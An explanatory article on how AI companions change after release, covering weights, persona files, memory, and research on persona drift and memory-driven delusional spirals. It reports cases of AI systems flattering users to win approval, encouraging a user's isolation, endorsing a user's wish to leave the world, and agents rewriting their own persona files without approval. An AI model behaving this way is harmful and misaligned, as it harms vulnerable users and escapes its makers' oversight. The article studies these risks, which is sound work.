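# Self-evolving software and AI companions: can a companion change its own behaviour in ways its makers did not intend?

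## What is an AI companion made of, and which parts can change after release?

An AI companion is a chatbot or device that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Users typically pick a name, an appearance and a kind of relationship, then talk to the character by text or voice. Replika, one of the best-known products, launched in 2017 and has had more than 30 million users, according to *Replika is building your next friend*, a late-2024 Masters of Scale podcast interview with Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda. Nomi, a rival, sells companions with long memories and allows sexual and violent themes.

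Makers of AI companions promise a character that stays recognisable and also comes to know its user. These promises are in tension, because a companion has to change to adapt to its user. Engineers call software self-evolving when it uses its own experience to alter the parts that determine its later behaviour, and companions already do some of this. Whether a companion can change in ways its makers did not intend depends first on what it is made of, since several of its parts can change and different people control them.

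### One message, start to finish

Suppose a user tells her AI companion, "I didn't get the job." The app generates the reply with a language model, a program that produces text by continuing whatever text it receives. A very large set of numbers inside the model, called the weights, determines how it continues any given text. The weights contain no record of this particular user, and thousands of other people may be talking to the same model at that moment. The app therefore combines her message with the information needed to make the reply sound like her companion, and sends the model this longer text, called the context.

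The context usually opens with the maker's instructions. Kuyda told Masters of Scale that Replika has a written "constitution" of what makes a good conversation and a good relationship, which goes into the prompts. Next comes the persona file, a stored description of the character's name, traits, values, limits and manner of speaking. Products differ in how they store this description and how much of it the user writes. According to eSafety's *Nomi.AI*, a guide from Australia's online-safety regulator, Nomi users choose key traits such as "confident" or "shy" when they create a companion. They cannot change those traits afterwards, but they can build on them and add a backstory.

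Then the app looks for memories, the records it keeps between conversations. The standard method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the app searches its store for entries that match the message and pastes them into the context. Kuyda pointed out that this works better for an assistant than for a friend. Someone who asks a factual question has more or less named what to look up. But when a user says she has just lost out on a job, the right thing to bring up might be a remark she made three weeks ago about her rent, which her message doesn't mention. Kuyda's solution is a second process that keeps checking which stored facts would be worth raising, without making the user feel watched. Finally, the app adds the recent conversation.

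The maker's filters may act on a model's reply before the user sees it, and some of what a companion says does not come from the model. In an older, undated post, Replika described classifiers that labelled every message from the user or the model as safe, unsafe, romantic, insult or self-harm. The company did not trust generated text for self-harm, so the app picked a reply from a set that staff had prepared.

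Finally, the app may store memories. According to a Replika help page, the system writes them automatically, and users can add or delete entries in a Memory tab. Nomi also has a feature called the Mind Map. Nerdbot's *The Birth of Deep AI Continuity* (2025), a contributed review that reads like an advertisement, describes it as a layer above the ordinary memories that groups them into linked concepts, which users can open and edit. The concepts start to appear after about 500 messages. A chat about a grandfather's career at NASA and a much later one about engineering might merge into a single entry on the family's engineering legacy. The system infers such entries about the user, and they can shape later replies as much as anything she typed herself.

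### Who can change each part

| Part | The maker | The user | The software itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Retrains or replaces the model, unless an outside supplier controls it | Has indirect influence, if the maker trains on votes or chats | Only in designs that run their own training |
| Persona file | Writes the default text and the template | Writes traits, backstory and notes | Only in designs that let the model edit the file |
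| Memory | Decides what the app stores and retrieves | Adds, edits or deletes the visible entries | Writes entries automatically from conversation |
| Tools and code (web access, image generation, scheduled messages) | Adds, removes and rewrites them | Switches some of them on or off | Only in designs that write or download their own tools |
| Instructions and filters | Sets and changes them | Usually has no access | Usually has no access |

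Memory is the part that all three parties routinely change in products on sale today. It is also the part where a user can most easily mistake the software's changes for her own.

The table mentions an outside supplier because the company that offers an app may not run the model behind it. According to Replika's *Privacy Policy*, third-party AI providers generate the companion's responses. If a supplier withdraws or alters a model, a Replika could behave differently even though nobody at Replika wanted to change its character. By contrast, Nomi's chief executive, Alex Cardinell, said in Digital Trends' *Nomi is one of the most unsettling (and amazing) apps* that the company has an in-house model trained on its own data, and that much of the rest must stay secret.

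### The general form of self-evolution

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write down what all self-evolving systems have in common. Their subject is agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as programming over many steps, but the scheme fits a companion with little adjustment. They bundle the changeable parts of a system into one symbol:

θ = (model, memory, tools, workflow)

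Workflow means the order in which the system does things, for instance searching memory, then drafting, then filtering. The persona file fits best under memory, though it has no category of its own, because it is also stored text that the app puts back into the context.

When the system finishes a task, it has a record of what happened, τ (the sequence of situations and actions), and some feedback, r. The feedback can come from outside, like a user's thumbs-up, or from the system's own grading of its work. An update rule f then takes the old parts, the record and the feedback, and returns new parts:

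θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

The rule may change one or more parts. The next task starts from θ′ and produces its own record and feedback, and then the rule runs again.

Suppose a user named Dana complains to her companion on Monday that her sister never calls. The companion suggests that she call her sister herself, and Dana gives the reply a thumbs-down. On Wednesday she complains again, the companion agrees that her sister is selfish, and Dana taps the heart. The app's memory process then stores a note: *Dana dislikes being told to call her sister and feels supported when I take her side.* On Friday the app retrieves the note, and the companion takes her side from the first line. In the notation, θ is the companion as it was on Monday, τ is the two conversations, r is the thumbs-down and the heart, and θ′ is the same companion with the note added. Nothing malfunctioned and the weights didn't change,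 but the app may have stored forty such notes by spring.

The makers choose f, but the value of θ after two hundred conversations with Dana also depends on Dana. Shao and colleagues describe the designer's goal as finding the rule that yields the highest total utility over a run of tasks, where utility is usually some measure of performance. Anything the measure omits has no influence on which rule scores highest. If Dana's companion is scored on her reactions, her relationship with her sister does not affect the score. Shao and colleagues give a commercial example of the same problem, in which a customer-service agent whose memory links refunds with good ratings starts offering refunds to people who have not asked for one.

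How many users a change affects depends on which part of the companion f can modify. A rule that writes only to memory alters one user's companion, while a rule that updates the weights from everybody's votes also alters the companions of people who never voted. If a product has no memory and no retraining, f returns θ unchanged, so each conversation starts from the same state.

### What "not intended" can mean

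When people complain that a companion changed in a way its makers did not intend, they might mean that nobody chose the change, that nobody foresaw it, or that it breaks a policy the maker has published. Actual cases often fit one of these descriptions but not another.

Replika explained in its older post, for example, that users tend to upvote replies that agree with them, and that a model trained on those votes may start agreeing too much. No one at the company wanted this flattery, but once staff had described the problem, they could hardly have called the next case unforeseen.

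In 2023, the company behind Replika deliberately tightened its safety controls after users complained that their companions sent sexual messages unprompted. According to Kuyda's interviewer at Masters of Scale, the company did not foresee that many other users would find their companions had a different personality and be upset.

A Nomi example shows how the policy test can give a different result from both. A reporter for Digital Trends began an innocent role-play, then typed little more than "go on" about a dozen times, and by the end the character was stabbing someone. It is hard to believe that anyone chose this, and the reporter had not asked for it. Yet Cardinell told the same reporter that conversations with Nomis should be "uncensored", and a violent turn in a role-play does not violate that policy. The same scene would be a breach in a product with strict written limits. A maker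 that promises little will therefore record few violations, so the policy test is a poor measure of how stable a companion's behaviour is.

The three descriptions also call for different evidence. An outsider can show a policy breach with only the published policy and the transcript. Showing that a change was unforeseen requires finding out what the staff knew, and showing that nobody chose it requires the company's record of its own decisions. Shao and colleagues coined "misevolution" for self-evolution that goes wrong in unintended ways. Their sense is closest to "nobody chose it", because they have in mind the side effects of a routine process.

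Drift is a change in behaviour, away from a recorded baseline, that nobody decided on, whereas a deliberate update has an author and a release date. The two can look identical to users, and makers do not always help them tell the difference. On a help page for people whose companion feels different after an update, Replika explains that updates may include new conversation data that the companion has not yet explored with them. It advises them to keep chatting and reacting until the companion feels like itself again. That may work where memory and feedback shape the companion's behaviour, but if the company has replaced the underlying model, reacting will not restore the old weights.

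Kuyda said in the interview that an overnight upgrade that would delight a ChatGPT user makes Replika's users feel they have lost their partner. The company therefore introduced a version history so that people could return to the model they had signed up with. She also said that the company has several models running in tests at any time. Two users may therefore be talking to different models, and one of them may have been moved between models without any change to her settings.

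Some changes are only partly the company's decision. When a company installs a new model, the app gives it the notes that accumulated under the old one. Staff chose the model, but they did not decide, and could not have reviewed, how it would interpret three years of notes about Dana and her sister.

### Do deployed weights stay frozen?

On the available evidence, the weights of large commercial models stay fixed after release. Transformer's January 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn* states that developers freeze a frontier model's weights when they deploy it. Praise in a chat does not change them, and what looks like memory is a separate database that the model can consult. One reason for freezing the weights is that training a network on new material tends to overwrite what it had learned before, a problem engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Another is that if every user's feedback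 altered the model immediately, a few determined people could teach it to be racist.

Later accounts from 2026 agree. In July, leerob wrote in *How we teach AI models* that conversations do not update a model in real time and that learning happens only in training. By early September, Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* had counted more than 20 startups built around learning after release. It describes emerging systems that save useful memories, revise their own instructions and test proposed changes, with a person approving the result. Routine changes to the weights remain harder, because companies would first need good ways to handle poisoned data, forgetting and audits, and to undo bad updates.

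A few designs do let weights change after release. The startup Engram advertises that its models "are always training", a line its founders discussed in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. They talk about absorbing the context of a task or a job, but a slogan on an investor's podcast is thin evidence about any deployed product, let alone a companion. Google's experimental Titans design keeps the core model frozen but attaches a small memory module that adjusts its own weights when it receives surprising input. A third method, low-rank adaptation, is already in commercial use. It adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model, and Transformer compares the memory each set needs to that of a short phone video. At that size, a companion maker could plausibly keep a separate set for each user. Neither Replika's policy nor Nomi's store listing mentions doing so.

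The weights are frozen only between releases, and user data can still shape the next version. The news item *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models* lists data from OpenAI's users among the training sources for GPT-5.6, released in 2026. Each update to the weights is deliberate, but nobody has read all the data that goes into it.

The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in January, as Transformer reported, that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. Freezing the model avoids this problem for the model itself, but only partly for a companion, because a test of the bare model doesn't cover the persona file or the memories that will be used with it.

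### What the makers say "learns"

Companies that make AI companions often say their products learn and grow, but they seldom say which part of the product does so. Mozilla Foundation's *Happy Valentine's Day! Romantic AI Chatbots Don't Have Your Privacy at Heart* reports finding little or no basic information about romantic chatbots, such as where their personalities come from and whether users can keep their chats out of training.

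In its app-store listing, Nomi promises a companion "evolving alongside you" that learns more about users' likes, dislikes and quirks the more they interact. It links this learning to short- and long-term memory. Users can also shape a Nomi's identity by hand through backstories and a feature called Shared Notes. The memories, backstories and notes are all stored text. Nomi does not say in the listing whether chats or ratings also alter the weights of its in-house model, and Cardinell's remark about secrecy does not settle the question.

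Replika has published more, but its statements are hard to reconcile. In its help pages, it tells users that voting on messages helps their companion "learn and improve over time", but does not say what changes. It also describes memory as layered, with some of it visible to users and a "deeper system" that draws on patterns from the whole conversation history. Upvoting a correct recollection reinforces it. Users therefore cannot see or directly correct some of what the companion has learned about them.

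Replika has given different accounts of whether user data changes its models' weights. In the older post, it said it used votes to fine-tune its language model. Kuyda said in 2024 that the company does not train models on conversations in the app, but that users' feedback leads to constant updating. Both statements can be true if a vote does not count as a conversation, but a thumbs-up is of little use for training without the message it belongs to. According to the current privacy policy, outside providers generate the replies, and their contracts forbid them to train on the data. Replika itself anonymises user feedback and "small portions" of messages and uses them to train its own safety algorithms and to "enhance chatbot performance".

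Replika's policy seems to mean that an individual Replika learns through memory and stored preferences, while pooled feedback adjusts the company's own classifiers. But the phrase "enhance chatbot performance" could cover more, and Replika does not disclose whether it includes a text-generating model. eSafety's entry on the app gives an older description that does not match the current policy, of a GPT-3 model that learns from what everyone types to their Replikas.

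Feedback can also change a companion more slowly, through people. Digi's *Downvoting*, a support page from a smaller companion maker, explains that downvotes let its team spot trends in conversation and improve the model. Because a member of staff looks at the pattern and decides what to do about it, the resulting change is an update rather than drift.

The question is open for two other well-known companies, Character.AI and Kindroid. Robo Rhythms, a blog, reports that Character.AI's privacy policy allows training on users' conversations and that its terms offer no way to opt out. This is a second-hand reading and should be treated as unchecked until someone compares it with the company's own text. Kindroid's claims about what its companions learn are also unchecked, which does not mean the company has failed to disclose this information.

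## How can a companion change while its model stays the same?

A model with fixed weights still gives different replies to different text, and the text an AI companion's model receives changes with every message. The conversation grows, and the app stores and retrieves memories. Either process can move the companion away from its persona. The effects of a long conversation should end when the user starts a new one, unless the app's memory carries them over.

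### Why the opening instructions lose force

The persona file usually sits near the start of the context. To produce each new token (a word or part of a word), the model gives every earlier token a weight, in a process called attention. Tokens with larger weights have more influence on what comes next. The weights add up to 1, so text added after the persona file can reduce the file's share. Suppose the file is 500 tokens long and the model spreads its attention evenly. The file gets half of the attention when the conversation is also 500 tokens long, but only a twentieth when the conversation reaches 9,500 tokens.

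Real models spread their attention unevenly. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tracked how much of its attention a small model, LLaMA2-7B, gave to its opening instructions. The share stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between one turn and the next. They explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which a chatbot's own text stays close to its starting representation, while the other speaker's messages add material further from it. If that is right, a user's messages weaken the persona file's influence more than the length of the conversation alone does.

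Their paper is also an early demonstration of drift within a conversation. They had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own instruction, such as to reply in French or to be joyful. To check whether a chatbot was still following its instruction at a given round, they replaced the latest message with a test question and scored the answer with a short program. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own instruction and took on the other copy's, so the French speaker would become more joyful as it stopped replying in French. GPT-3.5 also drifted within eight rounds.

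Li and colleagues had only seen attention and obedience fall together, so they offer fading attention as a hypothesis. They tested it by boosting the attention that the instructions received. If the instructions' share of attention is normally π, their method raises it to πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 0.05 becomes about 0.22. The chatbot then followed its instructions better, which is some evidence for the hypothesis, but it did worse on a general-knowledge test. Repeating the instructions before the user's messages had a similar effect and worked better late in a conversation, but used up context space. Both chatbots date from 2023, and newer ones may follow their instructions for longer.

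The French speaker's growing joy points to a second process. The transcript contains the model's earlier replies, which are examples of how the character talks, and the model tends to continue the pattern. If a companion has used a pet name in its last ten replies, another pet name is likely, even if the persona file describes someone reserved. An odd reply can make similar replies more likely in the same way.

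*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) examines where such patterns lead. Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics with seven models. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies settled into a characteristic style whatever the topic. When two different models debated, each moved towards the other's style, but unequally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, which took on its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, whereas GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. The paper also describes an earlier finding by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the exchange moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to near-wordless symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly amplified the other's positive tendencies. A person talking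 to a companion may interrupt such a loop or reinforce it, and debates between models cannot show which is more common.

### Which conversations move a model

Developers train chat models to play a default character, a helpful Assistant, and a conversation can move a model away from this character too. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for that movement in the models' internal activity. They used three models with downloadable weights (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) and instructed each to play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations over each character's answers to the same 240 questions, and did the same for the model answering as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two kinds of average:

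v = (mean activations as the Assistant) − (mean activations across the other characters)

Projecting a reply's activations onto v gives one number, which is high when the model is close to its default character and low when it is far away. To check that v was a natural direction, Lu and colleagues looked for the direction along which the characters' activations differed most, and it largely matched v. They also shifted the models' activations along this axis. Shifting them away from the Assistant made the models more likely to present themselves as someone else. For example, Qwen, told to act as an economist, claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Larger shifts often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

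To test how ordinary conversation affects the models, the researchers had other AI models play users with a backstory and something to discuss. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. Help with coding and writing kept the models close to the Assistant. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved all three models well away from it, whichever AI played the user. The messages that moved them away included emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience, and requests to write in a particular voice, all of which users also send to AI companions.

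The content of the user's latest message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply landed on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. The model's position therefore depends mostly on what the user has just said, which complicates the idea that a long conversation gradually causes drift by itself. But what the user says depends on the model's previous reply. A warm reply may invite a more intimate disclosure, which brings a reply still further from the Assistant. Drift of this kind would build up through the exchange, and a change of subject could reverse it. In one test, Lu and colleagues gave Qwen the role of a broker in insider information, and a series of practical questions later brought it back to its normal range.

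The further a model had moved from the Assistant in its first reply, the more often it answered a harmful question in the next one (the correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52). Distance is not harmful in itself, since the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers. Some of the case studies closely resemble companionship. A simulated user told Qwen about a trauma and said they were afraid to tell anyone else. As the user withdrew from other people, Qwen encouraged it and promised, "I will be with you forever". After a long conversation with a user who had grown attached to it, Llama endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind and did not treat it as an emergency.

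Lu and colleagues then limited the movement with a method they call activation capping. If h is the model's activations at some layer and τ is the lowest position allowed on the axis, then

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection onto the axis. If the projection is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ; otherwise it changes nothing. Capping at several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts designed to make a model misbehave by giving it a role. It did not lower performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. For emotional conversations, the evidence is a few case studies in which the researchers replayed the same user messages to a capped model. The capped model still offered support, but also suggested contact with other people.

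A companion maker could not copy this method as it stands. It requires access to the model's internals, which an app that rents its model from a supplier may lack. The default Assistant is also the wrong target for a companion. In Gemma, "romantic" was among the five characters furthest from the Assistant end of the main direction, so a romantic companion may start out in the region where harmful replies are more common, even before any drift. Capping it to the Assistant's usual range could flatten the character, although a capped Qwen still took on an assigned role. The maker would need to measure the intended persona and set limits around that. Lu and colleagues did not test real users or leading commercial models, so it is not known how well the results hold up with either.

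### What summaries keep

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation gets too long, some systems use compaction, which replaces its older part with a summary. Jordan Gąsior-Kavishe of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US policy organisation, suggested in Straight Arrow's *Why some chatbots keep talking when they’ve stopped making sense* that a summary may preserve odd behaviour rather than clear it away, especially in what it records about how users like to be treated.

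The most detailed data on compaction come from programming. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, collected 57 real sessions, most of them software work with AI coding agents, which contained 169 compactions. They copied each session at several points, asked each copy an unrelated question and then discarded the copy, so the question could not affect the session. One question was about the model's favourite programming language. In a fresh chat, a model might reply that it has no preferences, but after hours of debugging it might choose Python and explain why. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it kept to the default assistant manner. The researchers compared these scores with those for answers given after meaningless filler of the same length, so that any difference would reflect the session's content.

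The main comparison used one long session and 23 models from ten organisations. Seventeen of the models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. Compaction did not reliably reset the drift or make it worse. Across all 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of 0.03 points, within the 0.08 margin the researchers had set in advance as negligible. This somewhat eases Gąsior-Kavishe's worry, but a summary of a companion's conversations would probably contain much more about how the user likes to be treated than a summary of a coding session does.

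The drift was already present a tenth of the way through a session and declined slightly afterwards. Shuffled text and text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so real working material in general seems to shift a model's manner, regardless of the session's history. The size of the shift is uncertain. When Ding and colleagues ran one model, Claude Sonnet 5, on the whole collection, their main judge found an average gap of 0.165 points. Five different AI judges disagreed on whether the gap was above or below zero, though they agreed better on which models drifted more than others. A later test, in September 2026, found a gap of 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6. In the 23-model comparison, every model read a transcript that Claude had produced, so for most of them the result partly measures how readily they pick up another model's manner.

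These findings appear to conflict with those of Lu and colleagues, whose coding conversations barely shifted the models, but the two teams are probably measuring different things under the same name. Ding and colleagues studied much longer sessions in which the model used tools, and they scored its descriptions of itself. They also tried to reproduce the shift by steering a model along one internal direction, but failed.

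These methods transfer to companions more easily than the numerical results do. A maker could copy a companion's conversation, question the copy and discard it in the same way, but would need different scoring, because a companion is supposed to have a favourite song and opinions about its user. For a reserved character, becoming effusive would be the equivalent fault. A 78-token exchange that included a reminder that the model is an AI without preferences brought nearly every model back close to the top score, but it would break most companions' personas. A reminder of the companion's own character might work instead. In a separate test of whether models kept to a required output format, a neutral exchange with the same structure helped as much as the reminder, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from any interruption of this form.

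### When the persona drops out of the context

In the experiments so far, any opening instructions stayed in the context throughout, but a software fault can remove them. In February 2026, an always-on personal agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, answered an ordinary greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else and claimed that it could not message its user on Discord, the chat service they were using. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, reconstructed the incident. Paul received regular automated messages, called heartbeats, that prompted it to check for things to do. The first suspicion was that the repetition of these messages had gradually displaced the persona. But nothing went wrong in 46 tests with the persona in place, including a replay of the original conversation.

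The fault was in the program that passed messages to the model. When a session started, the program included the persona in the system prompt, the privileged instructions that precede a conversation. When the session resumed, it sent the conversation history without the persona. The model could still read earlier messages in which it had spoken as Paul, but it no longer had a system-level instruction to be Paul.

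Fraile Navarro then varied the two factors separately. At least one failure, such as treating Paul as a third party, occurred in 37 of 40 sessions when the program left out the persona on resumed turns, and in none of 20 when it sent the persona every time. All ten sessions that received just one heartbeat failed. But when the session had begun with a rich conversation between Paul and a person, and no heartbeat intervened, none of 20 sessions treated Paul as someone else. The earlier replies gave the model a pattern to continue, at least for a turn, while an automated status check provides very little of one.

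The change was also hard to see. When the user objected, as the real user had done, 13 of 37 affected sessions returned to normal conversation. In a larger follow-up, the researcher asked agents that seemed to have recovered, "who am I talking to right now?" Only one of 18 answered as Paul, and the rest answered as Claude. All 17 agents that had the persona in place answered as Paul. These counts use categories revised after coders disagreed about some replies. Under the original categories, the counts were none of 18 and 15 of 17. Putting the persona back restored Paul within the same conversation in all five attempts.

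This study covers one model and one persona, but it is more directly relevant to companions than the coding sessions are. A companion is also a named character that software must repeatedly put back into the context, and some companions send scheduled messages. If the persona file went missing, a user might not notice for days, because the recent conversation would keep the tone roughly right. Any limits written only in that file would also be missing. The fault changed the system's behaviour without anyone choosing the change and without any learning. The developers of OpenClaw, the software that Paul's system was built on, have since made it send the persona on every turn by default, but the older behaviour is still an option.

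### How a passing remark becomes a standing assumption

A new conversation clears most of what an old one put into the context, but memory puts some of it back. ChatGPT, a general assistant that some people also use for company, has two kinds of memory. According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, saved memories are details that users have explicitly asked it to keep. The other kind draws on past chats without such a request, so a user's past mention of liking Thai food may affect an answer about lunch. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT keeps only some details and selects the ones relevant to a reply. Turning memory off leaves the old chats in place, and turning it on again may produce new memories from them.

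A remark can change in meaning at each step of this process. Suppose Dana, after a bad week, tells her companion that she can't face her family. The app shortens this to "Dana finds her family stressful", which leaves out the bad week. Months later she asks for ideas for a birthday party, and the app retrieves the note because it matches on topic. Nothing in the note shows that it described a mood, so the model treats it as background and suggests a party with friends only. If Dana accepts, the app may store her choice as further evidence that she finds her family stressful.

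Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PreCoMem*, describe why ordinary memory systems are prone to this. Many of them append every observation or let new entries overwrite old ones by a fixed rule, and neither approach distinguishes a passing mood from a real change. The opposite failure, which they call old-memory pull, is continuing to rely on an entry that has gone out of date. In their own design, each memory m has a confidence w between 0 and 1, and the app ranks memories for a new message u by

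score(u, m) = w(m) × (α₁ · similar meaning + α₂ · shared words + α₃ · same topic)

where the α's are fixed weights that add up to 1. An ambiguous remark enters as a hypothesis with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.7. It becomes a fact only at 0.8, which takes repeated support, and guesses about moods or hidden goals fade if nothing confirms them. Dana's note would start as a guess and, if her family did not come up again, sink in the rankings. The gain in accuracy is modest. On one test of long-term dialogue memory, using GPT-4.1, the system answered 85.1% of questions correctly, against 84.0% for its closest rival.

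Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, study the same problem from the side of writing to memory. They use "persona" for the stored profile of the user, where companion makers would mean the companion's character. The two are connected, because a companion that misjudges its user will behave differently towards her. Their argument for caution fits in one line. Let M be how strongly the profile favours the truth over some particular error, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. After T turns,

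M_T = M_0 + Σ gₜXₜ

where Xₜ is how far the evidence in turn t favours the truth, and gₜ, between 0 and 1, is how much of that evidence the system lets into the profile. A careless system sets g to 1 every time. If misleading remarks turn up with probability ρ and each pulls the profile towards the error by γ on average, M shrinks by about ργ per turn. Starting from M = 3, with ρ = 0.2 and γ = 0.5, the profile loses its grip on the truth after about 30 turns, although the user has not changed at all. The calculation assumes that nothing pulls the other way. Real conversations contain confirming remarks too, so it describes a risk and cannot predict how quickly any actual profile will go wrong.

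Zhang and colleagues' system, CORE, can commit each piece of evidence to the profile, defer until there is more, or ignore it. They tested it with PERSIST, a set of scripted dialogues that first establish a user's preferences, then introduce partial or temporary cues, and finally apply social pressure such as urgency or appeals to the relationship. CORE scored 80.8 for recalling the established preferences under pressure, compared with 71.9 for the best rival method. When CORE could not choose between the three actions, its rate of committing unsupported evidence doubled, from 11.3% to 22.9%.

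When the pressure came before any preferences had been established, CORE wrongly committed conflicting evidence 20.9% of the time, compared with 11.6% afterwards. This matters for companions because new users may well arrive in an unusual state, such as being lonely or recently bereaved. But PERSIST is a controlled test of a small model, another AI judged most of the replies, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that it represents years of real use.

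Even an accurate profile can cause trouble. Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, told ChatGPT that he and his wife had separated so that it would leave her out of a holiday plan. In *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing*, a Wall Street Journal story published by Hindustan Times, he says that when he asked for help with his schedule, the chatbot suggested that the divorce was stretching him thin. When he complained about a frustrating day at work, it blamed the divorce again. He told it to stop bringing up the divorce, but this had no lasting effect.

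The stored fact was true and permanent, so PERSIST's rules would have allowed the system to commit it. The problem was that the system kept using it where it did not belong. A companion may be especially prone to this. For example, Replika's process for finding stored facts worth raising could well pick a divorce more often than a diet. Del Rosario eventually used separate chatbots for separate parts of his life, but that is of little use to someone who wants one companion to know about their whole life.

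Wrong attributions and stale facts can be harder to notice. In an example from the same article, a parent asks about a child's ADHD symptoms and later gets productivity advice tailored to attention problems she doesn't have. Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the newspaper that memory definitely steers a chatbot's answers, but that nobody really knows how much. Users usually can't tell which memories influenced a reply. Memory may also preserve a change in the companion's manner, as the note about Dana's sister did. In AI agents, accumulated memory can even make them less likely to refuse requests.

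### The April 2025 change to ChatGPT's memory

On 10 April 2025, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory from saved details to all of a user's past conversations. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* describes the addition as "insights ChatGPT gathers from past chats". Paying users got the feature first, and free users started to get it on 3 June, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2025).

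Some people believe that this change contributed to delusional spirals, in which long use of a chatbot strengthens false beliefs until the person loses touch with reality. Futurism, a technology news site, spoke to a man whose former wife came to believe she had discovered spiritual entities inside ChatGPT. He had talked with another husband in the same position, and both said the trouble began just after the April update. Chad Nicholls, an entrepreneur and machine-learning researcher, described a six-month obsession. He had told ChatGPT about his childhood in an abusive religious community, and its replies took on a religious tone and kept returning to painful memories. The only explanation he could find was ChatGPT's long-term memory.

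Similar claims appear in lawsuits. The family of Austin Gordon, who died by suicide after long emotional conversations with ChatGPT, argue that it used stored information to create deeper intimacy. Chat logs from his last conversation show references to earlier ones about his childhood and interests. These references are better evidence than a date because they show that ChatGPT drew on memory in the replies in question, but they don't show what would have happened without it. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, the model involved, and defends its work on safety.

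The timing alone doesn't show that memory caused the spirals. Later in April, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o so flattering that its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly admitted the problem. Either change, both or neither could have affected someone whose crisis began that spring. The husbands identified the date in hindsight, and Futurism was interviewing people who had been harmed, while the great majority of ChatGPT's users had no such crisis. Similar cases involve other chatbots, including Character.AI. In one of Lu and colleagues' case studies, Qwen encouraged a simulated user's delusions about a conscious AI within a single conversation, with no memory of earlier ones. A chatbot can therefore reinforce a delusion without such memory, though memory could make the process last longer or resume more easily.

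The staggered release offers a way to separate the causes. Between 10 April and 3 June, paying users had the new memory and free users did not. If both groups received the flattering version of GPT-4o at the same time, a larger rise in delusional conversations among paying users would suggest that memory contributed. The comparison would have to account for the fact that paying users probably talk to the chatbot more. Futurism reports no such analysis, which would need usage records that OpenAI holds.

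## Can a companion rewrite its own personality?

The notes about Dana changed how her companion replied but did not change its persona file, which people usually write. Some newer software also lets the model edit that file. A companion built this way could change its own stated character, and the new text would affect every later conversation.

### How a model edits its persona file

OpenClaw, the open-source framework behind the agent Paul, connects a language model to memory, scheduled tasks, tools and messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Discord. Its developers offer it as a personal assistant, but it has all the main parts of a companion. Bau Lab at Northeastern University runs several OpenClaw agents and describes their files in *Self-Adapting AI Agents on OpenClaw*. SOUL.md, the persona file, holds the agent's personality, values and manner of speaking. AGENTS.md holds operating rules,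 MEMORY.md holds long-term notes, and a folder of daily logs records what happened. All of these are plain text files that the agent can edit.

To edit SOUL.md, the model produces a command containing the new text, and OpenClaw saves it to the file. The next session starts from the new version. Nobody has to retrain the model or approve the change. An edit also affects more conversations than a new memory does, because the agent reads the file in every session, whatever the topic.

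OpenClaw encourages these edits. Its *SOUL.md template*, the default text for a new agent, opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It ends with "This file is yours to evolve. As you learn who you are, update it." The template also includes a rule that the agent should tell the user about any change. But that rule is in the same editable file, so it works only if the model keeps and follows it.

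A person can also suggest a personality change and have the agent make the edit. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* includes a prompt that users can paste to have the agent rewrite its own file with stronger opinions, more bluntness and some swearing.

Other frameworks use the same design, including Nous Research's agent framework Hermes, which also has a SOUL.md file. According to *use soul with hermes*, the software scans the file for signs of injected instructions at the start of each session, then uses it in place of the built-in identity. Because the scan looks for attacks, an ordinary-sounding change of character would probably pass.

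Suppose Dana's companion runs on software like this, with a persona file that describes it as warm but candid. One evening it stops questioning her version of a quarrel, and she tells it that it finally understands her. The daily log records that she relaxed when it agreed. That night, during a scheduled check, the model reviews the log and changes "candid" to "on Dana's side first". The next day the new line is in the context from the first message, and the companion also takes her side about her boss, a subject it had no notes on. She likes that too, the log records it, and at the next review the model finds more support for its edit.

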